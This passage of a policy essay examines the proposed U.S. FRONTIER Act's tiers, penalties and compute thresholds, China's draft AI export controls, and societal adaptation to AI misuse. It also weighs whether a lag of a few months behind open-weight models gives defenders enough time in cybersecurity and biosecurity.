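| Tier | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model's capabilities and risks, and report serious safety incidents |
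| Large | Revenue above 50 million dollars and spending of at least 1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework, and pay for an independent audit every year |
| Very large | Revenue above 5 billion dollars and spending of at least 10 billion | Give a licensed verification organisation continuing access to assess whether the safeguards are adequate |

*Each tier also has the duties of the tiers above it in the table. From the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).*

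The penalties are larger than California's because they apply per day. Each violation could cost up to a million dollars a day, or 365 million dollars over a year. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could also suspend it for 45 days under a provisional order or for 90 days under a renewable final order.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) might also limit the argument that a rival's weak safeguards excuse a company's own. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can get in similar form "from a source other than a foundation model", so a company couldn't use this exclusion just because Kimi K3 gives the same answer. But another part of the definition covers help with weapons only if that help "is not publicly available", and a company could argue that help from a model anyone can download is publicly available.

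The standard for adequate safeguards is fairly loose because verifiers would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A very useful model could therefore pass with safeguards that would be inadequate for a less useful one. thezvi likewise objects that the bill doesn't require developers to keep catastrophic risk below any particular level.

### Who would escape the standard

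A bigger problem is that the bill's computation threshold, like those already in force, would miss some capable models. At Epoch AI's estimated rates of improvement, a developer could use about $2\times10^{25}$ to $6\times10^{25}$ operations to match a model trained a year earlier with $10^{26}$.

Under the bill, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review the thresholds at least every two years but could only raise them. That restriction should reassure critics who fear that a regulator would extend the rules to small open-source projects, but it would also prevent the regulator from lowering the computation threshold as training gets cheaper.

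If the standard misses the developers most likely to have weak safeguards, it does little to stop attackers who search for the weakest model. In the earlier example of nine careful developers and one careless one, halving the risk at the careful nine while the tenth is not covered lowers the chance of a poorly guarded model only from 91 per cent to 90. The standard would still protect against attackers who stick with a familiar product, and it would keep the careful companies from weakening their safeguards.

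Under the bill, releasing a model's weights could count as a "substantial modification", which would require a new public report on the model's risks. An emergency order would help only if it came before the release. Another proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require large providers to be able to shut down access to a model. thezvi points out that the act covers only hosted models, because nobody can build such a switch into published weights.

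One weakness of independent verification is that a verifier that depends on developers for its income may hesitate to fail them. The FRONTIER Act would require verifiers to show that they are independent of the industry, and the government would revoke the licence of any verifier whose approved models turned out to be inadequately protected. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that helped develop this approach, argues that competing verifiers can improve their methods faster than lawmakers can update a statute. It also wanted the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe was imminent.

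On 19 November, Trahan outlined revisions that would let federal officials order such corrections and would leave stricter state laws in force. The July version would bar states from adding their own duties on frontier AI transparency, audits and incident reporting, so it would set a maximum standard as well as a minimum. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported on 29 November that Trahan hadn't released the full text of the revised version.

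The FRONTIER Act isn't close to becoming law. In September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a House floor vote in December. Lau and colleagues report that by 1 December Trahan was reworking the bill and might proceed without Obernolte. If it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) warns that divided government makes the timing and scope of any law uncertain.

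Governments can raise standards without a new law by refusing to buy models that fail a common safety test. This gives developers that sell to governments a direct reason to improve, but it has little effect on those that give their weights away. But some open-weight developers do want foreign customers. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) notes that Z.AI offers its models through American cloud services such as Amazon's. Those services could require a safety test before hosting a model, though anyone could still download the weights elsewhere.

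### China's draft controls and the scope for agreement

An agreement between the United States and China would cover almost all developers near the frontier. China's government has shown more interest in preventing misuse. On 16 October 2026, two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export-control list, 23 of them in AI. The draft would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and alter malware, and restrict exports of AI tools that find software flaws.

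The commerce ministry's explanation resembles American arguments for misuse safeguards. In Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, a spokesperson says such technologies could threaten everyone's security if "non-state actors or malicious entities" acquired them. China also has commercial and strategic reasons to control the exports, and the list includes items that have little to do with hackers, such as solar panels and chip designs.

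The draft might also require developers to get a licence to export the core technology of general-purpose models with at least two trillion parameters, which would include Kimi K3. Running a covered model on servers abroad would count as an export. But the controls wouldn't cover open-source technology that is already public, and other exports involving open-source AI could get automatic licences, so the controls as drafted might do little to stop the release of another model like Kimi K3. Their effect depends largely on whether officials treat a general model that is good at finding software flaws as a flaw-finding tool.

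The ministries accepted comments until 15 November, according to The News International's *China proposes tighter AI export controls amid US rivalry*. A requirement that exporters register any transfer of the 40 technologies took effect immediately and applies until the revised list comes into force. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found no precedent for such a system and suggests that officials are collecting information before they decide what to license. The controls will lengthen the lag if officials use them to delay dangerous releases, and will lower the chance that a Chinese model has inadequate safeguards if officials also require safeguards.

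China and the United States have also set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, which is useful but much less than a shared safety standard. An agreement on open weights would be easy to monitor, because either government could download a published model and test it. Hosted models are harder to monitor, because a company can change the safeguards at any time.

### Preparing for capabilities to spread

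Bernardi and colleagues argue that both limits and safeguards will work less well as training gets cheaper. A rule that applies at a fixed level of capability will cover more and more small organisations, and might one day cover individual citizens, which they consider impractical and undesirable. They therefore urge governments to adapt, meaning to reduce the harm that follows once a capability has spread. Adaptation does not change the number of developers, their safeguards or the lag.

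"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" divides adaptation to harmful uses of AI into avoidance, defence and remedy. Avoidance makes a harmful use less likely, such as by making it harder or more likely to be punished. Defence reduces the chance that an attempt succeeds, and remedy limits the damage if it does. A company facing emails that trick employees into revealing passwords can hide staff contact details (avoidance), train employees to recognise the emails (defence) and keep misleading documents on its servers so that stolen files are less useful (remedy).

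| Intervention | Cyberattack on a power company | Deliberate release of a pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Better detection of intruders and agreements to prosecute them across borders | Checks on orders for DNA and on the people who place them |
| Defence | AI tools that find and repair flaws, and shared information about attacks | Protective equipment, better ventilation and early detection of outbreaks |
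| Remedy | Backup systems and plans for rapid repair | Vaccines, treatments and spare hospital capacity |

*The cyber measures follow Bernardi and colleagues. The biological ones apply their framework to a threat outside their worked examples.*

Adaptation works whichever model an attacker uses, and it still works if every other policy fails. A power company with good backups is safer whether the attacker runs Kimi K3, breaks into a leading hosted model or uses no AI at all.

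The main objection to adaptation is that it makes the public pay for risks that companies create. Governments might also use it as an excuse to neglect safeguards, and some harms have no remedy. Bernardi and colleagues partly avoid these objections because they want adaptation to complement safeguards, not replace them. They compare it to climate policy, in which governments cut emissions and also build flood defences. Making developers pay for some of the preparation would reduce the cost to the public.

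### Whether a few months is enough

A lag of a few months helps ordinary cyber defence. Suppose a leading hosted model helps a company find and fix a serious flaw in software on a million machines, and each month the owners install the fix on half the machines that still need it. The number of vulnerable machines falls to 62,500 after four months and about 3,900 after eight.

The lag is much less useful for machines that nobody can update, such as some old industrial controllers. If these make up a tenth of the million, about 156,000 machines in total are still vulnerable after four months and 104,000 after eight. The extra four months does little for the machines that can't be updated, because their owners need money to replace them.

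Attackers could also use a capable open-weight model to turn a published fix into an exploit for unpatched machines, so software companies need to distribute fixes quickly as well as find flaws early.

Defenders can use the lag only if they have access to the leading model, and access before its public release would give them more time. But each new generation of models may find flaws that the last one missed, so defenders have to start again every few months.

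A few months is too short to build most biological defences unless work has already begun. Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes Covid-19 in January 2020, and the first vaccines to pass large trials won authorisation that December. That was exceptionally fast, but it took longer than the recent lag of open-weight models, which may be even shorter in biology. Vaccine developers also can't start on a specific vaccine until they know which pathogen to expect.

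Attackers may need more time in biology too, because a model's instructions don't give a novice laboratory skills. Companies that already screen DNA orders could use a few months' delay to improve their checks. But an attacker can look for a supplier that doesn't screen, so those improvements would achieve much more if the law required every supplier to screen. Better ventilation and stocks of protective equipment work against many pathogens, so governments can start on them without waiting for a model that makes a particular attack easier.
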